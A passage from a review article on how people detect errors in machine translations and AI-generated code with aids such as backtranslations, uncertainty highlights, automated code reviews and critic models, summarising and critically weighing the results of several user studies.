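| Question table | 66% → 77% | 54% → 69% | 78% → 85% |

Every aid except highlights significantly improved accuracy. Material for comparison raised it by about 11 percentage points, and verdicts raised it by 5 to 6 points.

The difference is clearer in sensitivity (d′), which in the pooled decisions rose by about 0.67 with either the backtranslation or the question table, 0.29 with the explanation and 0.23 with the highlights. The explanation also removed people's initial leaning toward acceptance, as their criterion c, a measure of response bias, fell from 0.27 to about 0. The other aids changed c by less than 0.1.

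The written explanation persuaded participants whether or not it was right. After reading it, they rejected 53% of the bad translations they had first accepted, compared with 47% for the question table, 42% for the backtranslation and 31% for the highlights. But they also rejected 24% of the good translations they had first accepted, compared with 8% for the backtranslation. Where missing an error is much worse than reviewing a translation unnecessarily, as with medical instructions, the explanation would therefore do about as well as the question table.

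Ki and colleagues define over-reliance as any change from a right decision to a wrong one, and found most of it when people were given the explanation. On average, all four aids reduced the number of bad translations people accepted, so none caused over-reliance in the narrower sense of accepting more bad translations than without the aid. Even with the best aid, people accepted nearly a third of the bad translations.

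The ranking of the aids is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. Their standard errors match those for 360 independent decisions per group, but only 18 people made those decisions. The paper also gives wider intervals for final accuracy, 63 to 76% with the explanation and 68 to 85% with the question table, which overlap considerably. The question-table group was already the most accurate before it saw any aid. No group judged the sentences twice without an aid, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. The advantage of comparison over verdicts may also be smaller with current language models, since they would probably write more accurate explanations than Llama-3.

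### Confidence and perceived usefulness

Ki and colleagues report confidence only combined with accuracy, in a confidence-weighted score that adds the participant's confidence divided by 5 for each right decision and subtracts it for each wrong one. The average rose from 0.16 to 0.24 with highlights, from 0.23 to 0.35 with explanations, from 0.19 to 0.39 with backtranslations and from 0.28 to 0.49 with question tables. An increase can come from more right answers, more confidence in them or less confidence in wrong ones, so we can't tell from these scores whether an aid made people more confident in their mistakes.

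Participants' helpfulness ratings did not closely match how much each aid improved accuracy. The explanation, the backtranslation and the question table each averaged 4.39 out of 5, although the explanation improved accuracy only about half as much as the other two. Highlights had the lowest rating, 3.83, and participants found them the most mentally demanding.

An earlier experiment found a larger gap between confidence and results. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers write messages for web forms, such as a request to a hotel, and translate them into Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword the English until they were satisfied with the result. Seeing a backtranslation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers did not rate the translations significantly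 better. Confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14).

This does not contradict the gain from backtranslation in the COVID-19 study, because the tasks were different. The web-form translations already averaged about 4.2 out of 5, so there was little to fix, and when a backtranslation looked fine, the translation usually was. To improve a translation, the writer also has to notice a problem and then guess which English wording will translate better, a step that isn't needed when a person only has to accept or reject the translation. One participant replaced "has expired" with "is out of date", which made the Czech worse.

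### Physicians and harmful mistranslations

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions from Google Translate, to 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They asked the physicians whether they would give each translation to a patient. The physicians first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw backtranslations, and the other 30 saw an automatic label stating whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning.

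The label improved the physicians' confidence-weighted accuracy and the backtranslation did not. But physicians with backtranslations were much better at stopping the translations that bilingual physicians considered clinically harmful:

| Source sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Rejected with backtranslation | Rejected with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of epilepsy and its medication | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
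| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The label was often wrong about these sentences. Of the nine translations with moderate or greater clinical risk, it marked two as consistent with the source and another five as keeping most of the meaning. A physician who trusted the label had little reason to reject those seven. Someone who knew the correct instruction could spot a wrong one in a backtranslation of the same text.

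Some of the backtranslation's advantage may be response bias. Physicians who saw backtranslations scored higher on inadequate translations, but those who saw labels scored higher on adequate ones, as one would expect if backtranslations made physicians more inclined to reject everything. A backtranslation can also make a good translation look bad by introducing errors of its own, or hide an error by happening to repair it. The physicians were more confident about using the quality label in their work, rating it 2.6 out of 5 compared with 1.6 for backtranslation, even though the label let more of the harmful errors through.

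### What a mark tells someone who cannot check it

One participant in the COVID-19 study wrote of the highlights, "I can't even judge how wrong/right the error detection is". This reader could see that the system predicted an error at a coloured Spanish word, but not what the word meant, what it should have said, or whether the system was right. They might recognise a number or a name, but otherwise they could learn little from the position of the mark. Even a poor detector can help bilingual readers, because they can check each mark and dismiss the false ones, but a reader who has to take every mark on trust can do little better than the detector itself.

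How much to trust a mark also depends on how common errors are, which the display does not show. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports clinically important errors in 7% of AI-translated sections in Spanish, 52% in Chinese and 92% in Somali. If a detector marked 70% of the sections with such errors and 30% of those without, about 5 of every 33 marked sections in Spanish (15%) would contain an important error, compared with about 36 of every 51 in Chinese (72%). A mark should therefore worry a reader much more in Chinese than in Spanish, but a reader who knows neither language cannot tell this from the text. In both languages, the detector would miss 30% of the sections with important errors.

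Highlighting words the reader understands does not help if the error detector is weak. Zouhar and colleagues highlighted the English source words that seemed to have caused errors, so that writers could see which part of their message might be mistranslated. The highlights did not appear to be useful, and participants also said they were not. Zouhar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the detector, whose F1 score for wrong words was only between 0.14 and 0.37.

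*Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) introduced more informative marks, which highlight a phrase in each text to show where the meanings differ, for example "national anthem" in English and *chant patriotique* (patriotic song) in French. The method uses a model that scores how closely two sentences match in meaning. It tries deleting corresponding phrases from both sentences, one pair at a time, and highlights the pair whose removal brings the remaining text closest in meaning, with a preference for short phrases. It repeats this until the model scores the rest as equivalent or no deletion helps enough.

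These highlights helped people who could read both languages. In one experiment, bilinguals looked for small differences of meaning in English–French and English–Spanish sentence pairs. Those with highlights were more accurate and agreed with one another more often, although the groups were small and the researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. In another experiment, 40 people proficient in Portuguese and English looked for serious translation errors. With highlights, they found a significantly larger share of the errors that reversed a sentence's meaning, such as "harms" in place of "benefits", and their false alarms did not change significantly. Participants complained of false highlights, and some worried that relying on the highlights would make them miss errors elsewhere.

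Briakou and colleagues did not test people who spoke only one language. Paired highlights would probably help these readers more than highlights on the foreign text alone, because the highlighted phrase in their own language would show whether the possible error involved a dose, a date or something trivial. They still could not confirm that the foreign phrase was wrong.

A reader who cannot check a mark can send the text to someone who can. Han, Balepur and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) with 45 people whose French ranged from basic to fluent. Participants heard French sentences, read English machine translations and chose which ones to send for professional retranslation. An automatic system then used the resulting text to answer a question. Participants earned points when it answered correctly and lost points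 for each sentence they had sent.

The system answered 70% of the questions correctly when participants had seen error highlights, compared with 65% when they had seen no aid. But participants with highlights earned the fewest points, 38.5 on average compared with 46.9, because they often sent any marked sentence for professional review. These differences are uncertain, with only 15 people in each group. The detector also compared the machine translation with a correct English version of the speech, which it would not have in practice. For a reader with no French, sending every marked sentence may still be reasonable if professional review costs little compared with the harm a missed error would do.

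## Programmers shown which tokens of generated code are uncertain

Programmers can check for themselves whether a marked token is wrong, as professional translators can, and they can also run the code. Tests often show that something is wrong without showing where, so marks on individual tokens might shorten the search. The marks could matter even more for mistakes that the tests do not cover, because the programmer may have no other warning.

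In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, an early controlled study, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large American technology company three pieces of faulty code to correct. One had no highlights, another had highlights on the tokens with the lowest generation probability, and the third had highlights on the tokens that other programmers had most often edited. Half of the participants had used Python for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI completion tool.

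### Two ways to choose the marked tokens

The researchers gave the June 2022 version of OpenAI's Codex model "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and picked three answers that contained errors but were worth repairing. The tasks were to decide whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5, to write a number in base 7, and to find the most common word in a paragraph. Participants had ten minutes for each task and could run unit tests, which automatically compare a program's output with the expected output.

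Vasconcelos and colleagues expected generation probabilities to mislead programmers, for example by marking a new variable's name just because the model had many suitable names to choose from. They thought it would be more useful to show how likely a programmer is to need to change each token.

To estimate how likely each token was to be edited, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same pieces of code, with six working on each piece. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. The researchers call this the edit model. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited, a total of 203 characters over the three tasks. They set the threshold for generation probability at 0.694 so that highlighting the tokens below it would mark a similar amount of text, 205 characters.

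The threshold of 0.694 is high enough to mark many tokens to which the model gave a higher probability than all the alternatives together, and a lower threshold might have produced fewer false marks. Although the totals were equal, the results differed between tasks. Most of the edit model's highlights fell in the prime-factor task, where Codex had written Ruby instead of Python. In the base-7 task, the edit model marked only a "0" that the program wrongly added to every answer, while the generation probabilities marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". In the common-word task, the edit model marked exactly the two errors. The generation probabilities marked one of them, along with a comment and some correct code.

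### Faster work without a clear gain in correctness

The table gives the averages for each version. The p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the highlights had no effect.

| | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | 0.002 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.145 |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | 0.009 |
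| Workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | 0.228 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 | <0.001 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.03 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 0.068 |

Programmers worked faster with the edit model's highlights, but the study did not show that they fixed more errors. They passed more tests with these highlights in all three tasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even the gain in speed is clear only in comparison with the generation-probability highlights (p = 0.003). Compared with no highlights, participants saved about 40 seconds (p = 0.066). Highlighting by generation probability did not significantly improve anything.

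The ten-minute limit makes both results harder to interpret. With no highlights and with generation-probability highlights, 70% of participants ran out of time, compared with 44% with edit-model highlights. The limit therefore probably hid part of the difference in speed, and it also made the test results partly a measure of speed. In the base-7 and common-word tasks, everyone who finished in time passed every test, so the higher pass rate with the edit model may mostly mean that more people finished.

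On the prime-factor task, by contrast, participants who finished in time passed all the tests if they had no highlights, but only 33% with highlights based on generation probabilities and 50% with highlights from the edit model. At most 11 people did this task in any version, so these figures may be unreliable. They are also consistent with highlights leading people to submit code too early.

Participants rated the edit model's highlights as more useful, but the average rating of 3.92 was about neutral. Some said they could see where the code might be wrong but not what to do about it. Thirteen people ranked the edit-model version first, nine chose the one without highlights and eight chose generation probabilities. These rankings are weak evidence about the highlights, because each person used each version on a different task and often judged the code itself. One participant put the generation-probability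 version first "because it gave me Python code that worked".

### Where the edits fell

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared programmers who saw the highlights with people who could not see them, to separate needed edits from those that the highlights provoked. The later QE4PE study made the same comparison.

Participants edited 65% of the tokens that the edit model highlighted, and 47% of the same tokens when they were not highlighted. Most of the editing would therefore have happened anyway, but the highlights added to it. For tokens with a low generation probability, the figures were 26% with highlights and 23% without, so programmers mostly ignored these highlights. One said that the highlights appeared on every second or third line and were just noise.

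Judging by edit rates, the highlights do not appear to have drawn effort away from unmarked code. With the edit model's highlights, participants edited 13% of the unmarked tokens, compared with 21% of all tokens without highlights. The paper reports this difference as significant, but the 21% includes the tokens most in need of editing. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that participants without highlights also edited about 13% of the tokens that the edit model left unmarked.

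However, edit counts don't measure how carefully people read. Several participants said they took a missing highlight as a sign that code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

In the base-7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass every unit test, but the program would still fail in one special case that the tests did not cover. The code to handle that case was missing, so there was no token to highlight. Three of the nine participants with the edit model submitted code with this fault, as did three of the ten with generation probabilities and two of the eleven without highlights. The rates are too similar, and the groups too small, to attribute the fault to the highlights. But participants who missed it submitted after an average of 6.8 minutes with the edit model, 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with generation probabilities.

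### Why this was a favourable test

The edit model's highlights marked where six people had corrected a particular program, and were shown to someone correcting the same program, so the model did not have to predict anything about new code. This makes the highlights similar to the oracle highlights in the translation studies, and Vasconcelos and colleagues call it a best case. Even so, the six people's edits were an imperfect guide to what other programmers would change. At least two-thirds of the original six had edited each highlighted token, but only 47% of the later participants did so when they saw no highlights. The researchers attribute the drop to the small sample and the time limit.

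The tasks were also favourable, because every piece of code contained errors and the unit tests showed participants when errors remained. The experiment therefore tested whether highlights help people locate errors they already know exist. A reviewer deciding whether code is safe to accept often does not know whether it contains any. Since no participant received a correct program, the study also could not measure false alarms or separate sensitivity from response bias.

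Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training an edit model on a large scale, using companies' existing records of how users change the code that completion tools suggest. But programmers also edit code to suit their own style, so some highlights would mark matters of taste. Mistakes that programmers usually overlook would rarely appear in the records as edits, so the model would learn to leave them unmarked.

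The result also comes from 2022 models. Current models rarely answer a request for Python with Ruby or fail exercises this simple, so highlights would now have to mark subtler errors, which are harder to predict and harder for a programmer to confirm.

### Predicting edits in code that nobody has corrected

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tried to predict which parts of newly generated code would need editing. They had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o write solutions to problems from four collections, one of which contains real functions from popular GitHub projects. When a solution failed its tests, stronger models searched for the smallest change that would make it pass, and the tokens that had to change counted as wrong. These labels depend on tests rather than on what programmers happened to notice, so they avoid some of the weaknesses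 of edit records.

The researchers scored each method partly by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The Brier skill score compares this with a forecast that gives every line the same average probability:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the method / Brier score of the constant forecast)

Suppose 20% of the lines in a program need editing. Predicting a 20% chance for every line gives a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A method that scores 0.128 has a skill of 0.2, because its squared error is a fifth smaller. A method with a skill of 0 is no better than predicting 20% for every line.

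The table shows the results for lines of GPT-4o's code. The separation score is the measure used earlier for detectors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Separation, all problems | Skill, all problems | Skill, GitHub functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o's own rating of each line | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
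| Trained classifier, smaller model | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Trained classifier, larger model | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Generation probabilities were again a poor guide. The trained classifiers, which used the internal states of a separate model as it processed GPT-4o's code, did best overall. But their skill fell to 0.08 or less on the GitHub functions when their training data included none. A classifier that works on practice problems may therefore help little in ordinary software work.

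On the GitHub functions, the best method was to have GPT-4o write five more answers and check how often each token of the original reappeared. A token that reappears in three of the five gets a confidence of 0.6. This method needs no training on past errors, but it requires five extra generations.

All the skill scores in the table also depend on Platt scaling, a correction that fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples to turn raw scores into more realistic probabilities. Without it, generation probabilities had a skill of −0.34, much worse than the constant forecast. Gros and Devanbu did not test any of these signals on programmers, so nobody knows whether a skill of about 0.2 is enough to help them find errors.

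### Confidence signals in a working editor

Recalibrating a model's confidence takes far fewer resources than training an error detector. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested recalibration on records from JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. The researchers presented it at FSE, a software engineering conference, in July 2026.

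The data covered 24.8 million code completions in Java, Python and Kotlin on about 760,000 devices between January and July 2025. All came from Mellum-4b, a 4-billion-parameter JetBrains model. The researchers averaged the token probabilities in each suggestion into one confidence score, as the medical display described earlier does for each word. They then compared this score with whether the developer accepted the suggestion, which happened 26% of the time.

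When suggestions were grouped by raw confidence, each group's confidence differed from its acceptance rate by about 30 percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of 0.301). Platt scaling reduced this error to 0.092. But the skill score rose only from −0.558 to −0.015, so the corrected confidence still predicted acceptance no better than assuming a 26% chance every time.

These two results are compatible because a forecast can be calibrated without distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones. A tool that reported 26% for every suggestion would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless for deciding which ones to check. Platt scaling also keeps the suggestions in the same order as long as its curve slopes upward, so a display that marked the 10% of suggestions with the lowest confidence would mark the same ones before and after the correction.

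Separate curves for each programming language brought no consistent improvement. Updating the curve for each developer helped a little, raising the average skill to 0.020, and to 0.024 for the most active users. These gains are small compared with the variation between users (standard deviation 0.107). A separate curve for each of a developer's projects did worse than the general curve when there was little data, with a skill of −0.040.

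Despite its size, the study provides limited evidence about catching errors. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of correctness, since a developer may reject a correct suggestion in favour of another approach or accept a faulty one and fix it later. The confidence scores applied to whole suggestions, so they do not show how well individual token probabilities would work as highlights. Developers also saw no confidence signal while they worked.

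The researchers studied displays separately, through design sessions with three professional designers, interviews with five developers and a survey of 153 more. The interviewed developers preferred explanations to numbers, and marks on several lines at a time to marks on single tokens. The programmers in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues had also objected to exact percentages, but they liked marks on tokens, and many preferred darker shading for greater uncertainty. Both groups wanted to control how much the tool marked.

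In the survey, 51.4% of developers preferred coloured lines in a panel of newly generated code, 37.2% preferred a coloured signal beside automatic completions, and 11.5% wanted neither. Koohestani and colleagues conclude that developers prefer colours to numbers, but both designs in the survey used colour, so the evidence for this comes mainly from the interviews. Developers rated both designs at a median of 3 out of 5 for usefulness. They were judging still images, so the survey cannot show whether either signal would change what code they accept.

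### Highlights with alternatives attached

User studies of highlighting in generated code are still rare, and new tools continue to appear without them. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a display that colours code by generation probability and lets users replace a token and continue generating from there, but it reports no test with programmers. For changes awaiting code review, *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) checked highlights against the lines that had caused past outages, which tests the accuracy of the highlights more than their effect on reviewers.

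The main exception is *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), a study of a completion tool of the same name. An early version of the tool highlighted tokens by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. Early testers found this overwhelming because it marked trivial choices such as variable names. It also failed to mark insecure functions that the model gave high probability because they were common in its training data.

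HiLDe therefore has a second model rate how much each alternative token would change the program's behaviour. The tool uses these ratings to adjust the probabilities, so that it highlights a choice between a safe and an unsafe function but not a choice between two variable names. Clicking a highlight opens a list of alternatives, with a short explanation of how each would change the code.

Eighteen people, nearly all of them students, completed two programming tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete alternatives. The tasks made security mistakes easy, but the researchers did not tell participants to look for them. Code written with HiLDe averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities, compared with 3.89 for the ordinary assistant (p = 0.01). Participants deliberately repaired vulnerabilities 42 times, 71% of them while using HiLDe.

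Participants using HiLDe also worked more slowly. They spent an average of 76 seconds before accepting a suggestion, compared with 36 seconds for the ordinary assistant, and took about two minutes longer per task, although the difference in task time narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). HiLDe's highlights led many participants to ask questions they would not otherwise have asked, whereas highlights in the 2022 code had saved time by marking errors that participants were already trying to fix. Participants' confidence in their solutions was high and about the same with both tools, at 4.4 and 4.5 out of 5, even though several vulnerabilities remained in the code.

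The experiment does not show how much of this improvement came from the highlights, because HiLDe also supplied alternatives and explanations. In the password task, every solution written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely. That assistant suggested only one method, which was weak, while HiLDe listed stronger ones. A highlight alone would have drawn participants' attention to the method, but few of them knew enough about security to name a better one. The programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment had said they did not need lists of alternative tokens, since they could easily retype a wrong symbol themselves.

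The alternatives could also lead participants to an incomplete fix. In a task that required restricting file access to one folder, HiLDe users often chose an alternative that blocked one way out of the folder but still allowed access through links to files elsewhere. None of them chose the function that would have prevented this.

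## Code reviewers given marked locations and written critiques

Programmers using a completion tool check code as they write it, and they know what they want it to do. A code reviewer judges a finished change by a colleague or an AI agent before it joins a project's shared code, and may have no failed test to start from. Automated review tools usually attach a written comment to a line or block of code, which gives the reviewer both a marked location and a claim about what is wrong. The reviewer can check the claim, but it takes time to read and may be false.

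### Starting from an automated review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested such comments on 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs, each of which had a Java and a Python version. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. The rest were functional errors, such as converting numbers to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16.

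The researchers compared three conditions:

- No automated review.
- A review by GPT-4, with each comment attached to the code it concerned.
- A complete review, with one correct comment for every planted issue. The researchers wrote these comments, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told participants that they were machine-generated.

Participants could keep, change or delete the comments and add their own. The analysis covered 24 reviews per condition, balanced so that each condition included the same programs.

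| | No automated review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but did not find more of the planted ones. The additional issues were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted issues 2.2 on average, compared with 1.8 for the other issues that unaided reviewers found and 1.6 for the other issues that GPT-4 raised.

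Tufano and colleagues' experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Their statistical model implies a 95% interval wide enough that GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue.

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues in each GPT-4 review. Developers seem to be more selective in ordinary projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes AI agents suggested in reviews, compared with 56.5% of those human reviewers suggested. However, keeping a comment in a review takes less commitment than changing the code. Neither figure shows how often people accept false comments, since Tufano and colleagues did not count the false ones that reviewers kept.

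Even the complete review did not save time, probably because participants still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time records. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises an industrial study of 4,335 changes, which also found that changes took longer on average to close with automated reviews.

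Confidence barely differed between conditions. Developers given the complete review usually reported every planted issue, but they were hardly more confident than those who found half of them without help. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mostly on understanding the program, and that a list of problems does little to improve that understanding.

### Where reviewers looked

GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted issues on average. If reviewers had kept all of these and searched for the rest as well as unaided reviewers did, they would have found about 71% in total:

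share found = m + (1 − m) × u = 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

Here m is the share of issues the automated review marks, and u is the share of unmarked issues the reviewer finds. The actual result of 50% implies a u of only about 0.14. This is a rough estimate because it combines an average with a median. Some reviewers may also have deleted correct comments, and the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people to find too. But the gap is large enough to suggest that reviewers searched less well for unmarked issues.

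The locations of their comments support this. Across the 24 reviews in each condition, unaided developers commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review and 407 for those who started from the complete review. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in every condition, so the totals were lower because the automated reviews led different developers to comment on the same code. On the Java program for converting numbers, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues at places where neither of the others had commented, compared with three issues for the three reviewers who started from GPT-4's review.

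This overlap matters when several people review the same change. For example, two unaided reviewers who each found a random half of the issues would together find 75%, with the second adding 25 percentage points. If both started from the same automated review, kept the 42% of issues it found, and each found a random 14% of the rest, they would together find about 57%, with the second adding only about 7 points.

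In the experiment, developers found as many planted issues with GPT-4's review as without it. The issues GPT-4 found seem to have replaced some that developers would have found themselves. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes the experiment as showing that an automated starting point is counterproductive, which overstates the effect on error detection.

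A better automated reviewer would reduce the harm from people searching unmarked code less thoroughly. If it marked 90% of the issues and human reviewers still found only 14% of the rest, they would find about 91% overall, compared with 95% if they searched the unmarked code as well as before. Current models probably find more of these issues than GPT-4 did. But human reviewers would still catch few of the errors the automated reviewer missed, which is a problem if those errors are the serious ones.

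### Labels that show only where code came from

Some review tools mark code as AI-generated. This label may make reviewers more careful, but it does not show whether or where the code contains an error. If an AI agent wrote the whole change, the label applies to every line.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before AI coding tools were common, but the researchers labelled selected segments as the work of a fictional AI tool, with a highlight, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Each segment carried the label for some participants but not others, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

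Participants looked longer at labelled code, although the label made little difference when the code was short and simple. On one six-line segment, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. On a more complex 25-line segment, it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%.

The label did not change the length of saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make between fixations. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time without reviewing more thoroughly. But saccade length is only an indirect measure of thoroughness. They also cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra time could have been useful.

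The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers did not measure whether participants found the faults. They planted faults in both labelled and unlabelled code only to make the task realistic, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. They also measured gaze only within the selected segments, so the results do not show whether the extra time spent there meant less time on other code.

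The prompt may explain some of the extra time. Fourteen participants said they used it, some as documentation and others as a requirement to check the code against. Participants who compared the code with the prompt could spot a mismatch, which the words "AI-generated" alone would not have allowed.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, whether the revision was right or wrong. Participants accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

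Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. A note that the author had used AI did not detectably affect the engineers' ratings or the number of comments they left. A junior job title for the author lowered their ratings of the same code's quality, readability and security, but not the number of comments. Butler and colleagues do not report how many bugs the engineers found.

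These results contrast with what reviewers say about themselves. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61% reported needing more evidence to approve AI-written changes than human-written ones. Their review of earlier research includes one experiment that favours labels, in which Tang and colleagues found that telling people a language model had written some code led them to check it more in some ways and improved their performance. But that experiment had only 28 participants, all students, who were repairing code rather than deciding whether to approve it.

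### Critiques attached to quoted code

A written critique gives a reviewer much more to check than a label does. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find problems in code written by ChatGPT. Each critique consisted of several comments attached to quoted parts of the code.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open only files within a certain folder. CriticGPT quoted the line that checked the folder and wrote that users could get around it with links or a folder of a similar name. Users of HiLDe, the completion tool described earlier, had often overlooked links in a similar task. Unlike a coloured token, a comment can name such a danger. But the function CriticGPT recommended only compares the text of file paths, so it would fix the problem with folder names but not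 the one with links.

To get errors they could count, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the contractors to run an AI critic on the altered code and check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs harder to find. A second test set contained ChatGPT's own errors that human raters had already noticed. These were generally easier to find and less severe.

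Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it identified the known bug, missed any serious problem, made trivial complaints or described a fake problem. They agreed more about whether a critique identified the known bug than about the other questions.

Contractors from the same pool wrote the human critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. Some worked alone, while others received a form prefilled with the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

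The critic alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people alone did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to people writing shorter reviews, but also to people not knowing particular libraries well and to some bugs being difficult.

One comparison used ChatGPT's own errors to test people alone, CriticGPT alone, and people working with CriticGPT. People with CriticGPT covered serious problems much more completely than people alone, but no more completely than CriticGPT alone. People alone invented the fewest bugs and made the fewest trivial complaints, CriticGPT alone produced the most of both, and people with CriticGPT fell in between. Raters preferred the assisted critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT's own critiques.

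People therefore contributed mainly by removing the critic's mistakes. They often deleted its comments but seldom added new ones. The developers who started from GPT-4's review behaved similarly, but here the pattern is weaker evidence that the critic narrowed people's search, because contractors working alone also made few comments.

The number of marked locations affected both kinds of error. The researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total score:

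total score = predicted human rating + λ × number of quoted passages

A higher λ favours critiques with more comments, which report more real bugs but also more invented ones. When they covered the same share of serious problems, people working with the critic wrote critiques with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic produced alone at any setting tested.

All the code in these comparisons contained a known error, so the results do not show whether critiques would lead people to reject correct code. A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to answering this. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, with a critique of each but without running the code. A general tendency to reject code would not help them choose, so this experiment is a better test of sensitivity, the ability to tell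 right from wrong. The critiques did not significantly help. The critic was an early version that often missed the bugs in these solutions, so a stronger one might have helped.

The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference arises because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Contractors may also have accepted some false criticisms.

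### Searching beyond the marked places

Reviewers who are directed to risky code can still find errors on their own. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) tested Gherald, a tool that shows how experienced a change's author is and how many bugs its files and methods (named blocks of code) have had. In an experiment with 48 participants, those who used Gherald found significantly more of the known defects than those who did not. They also tended to find them faster, but that difference was not significant.

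Gherald marks a risky area without naming a specific error, so reviewers still have to search for one. GPT-4's comments contained specific claims to accept or reject, so reviewers may have felt finished once they had gone through the list. This could explain why only Gherald's users found more errors, but the two experiments also differed in their programs, participants and kinds of information.

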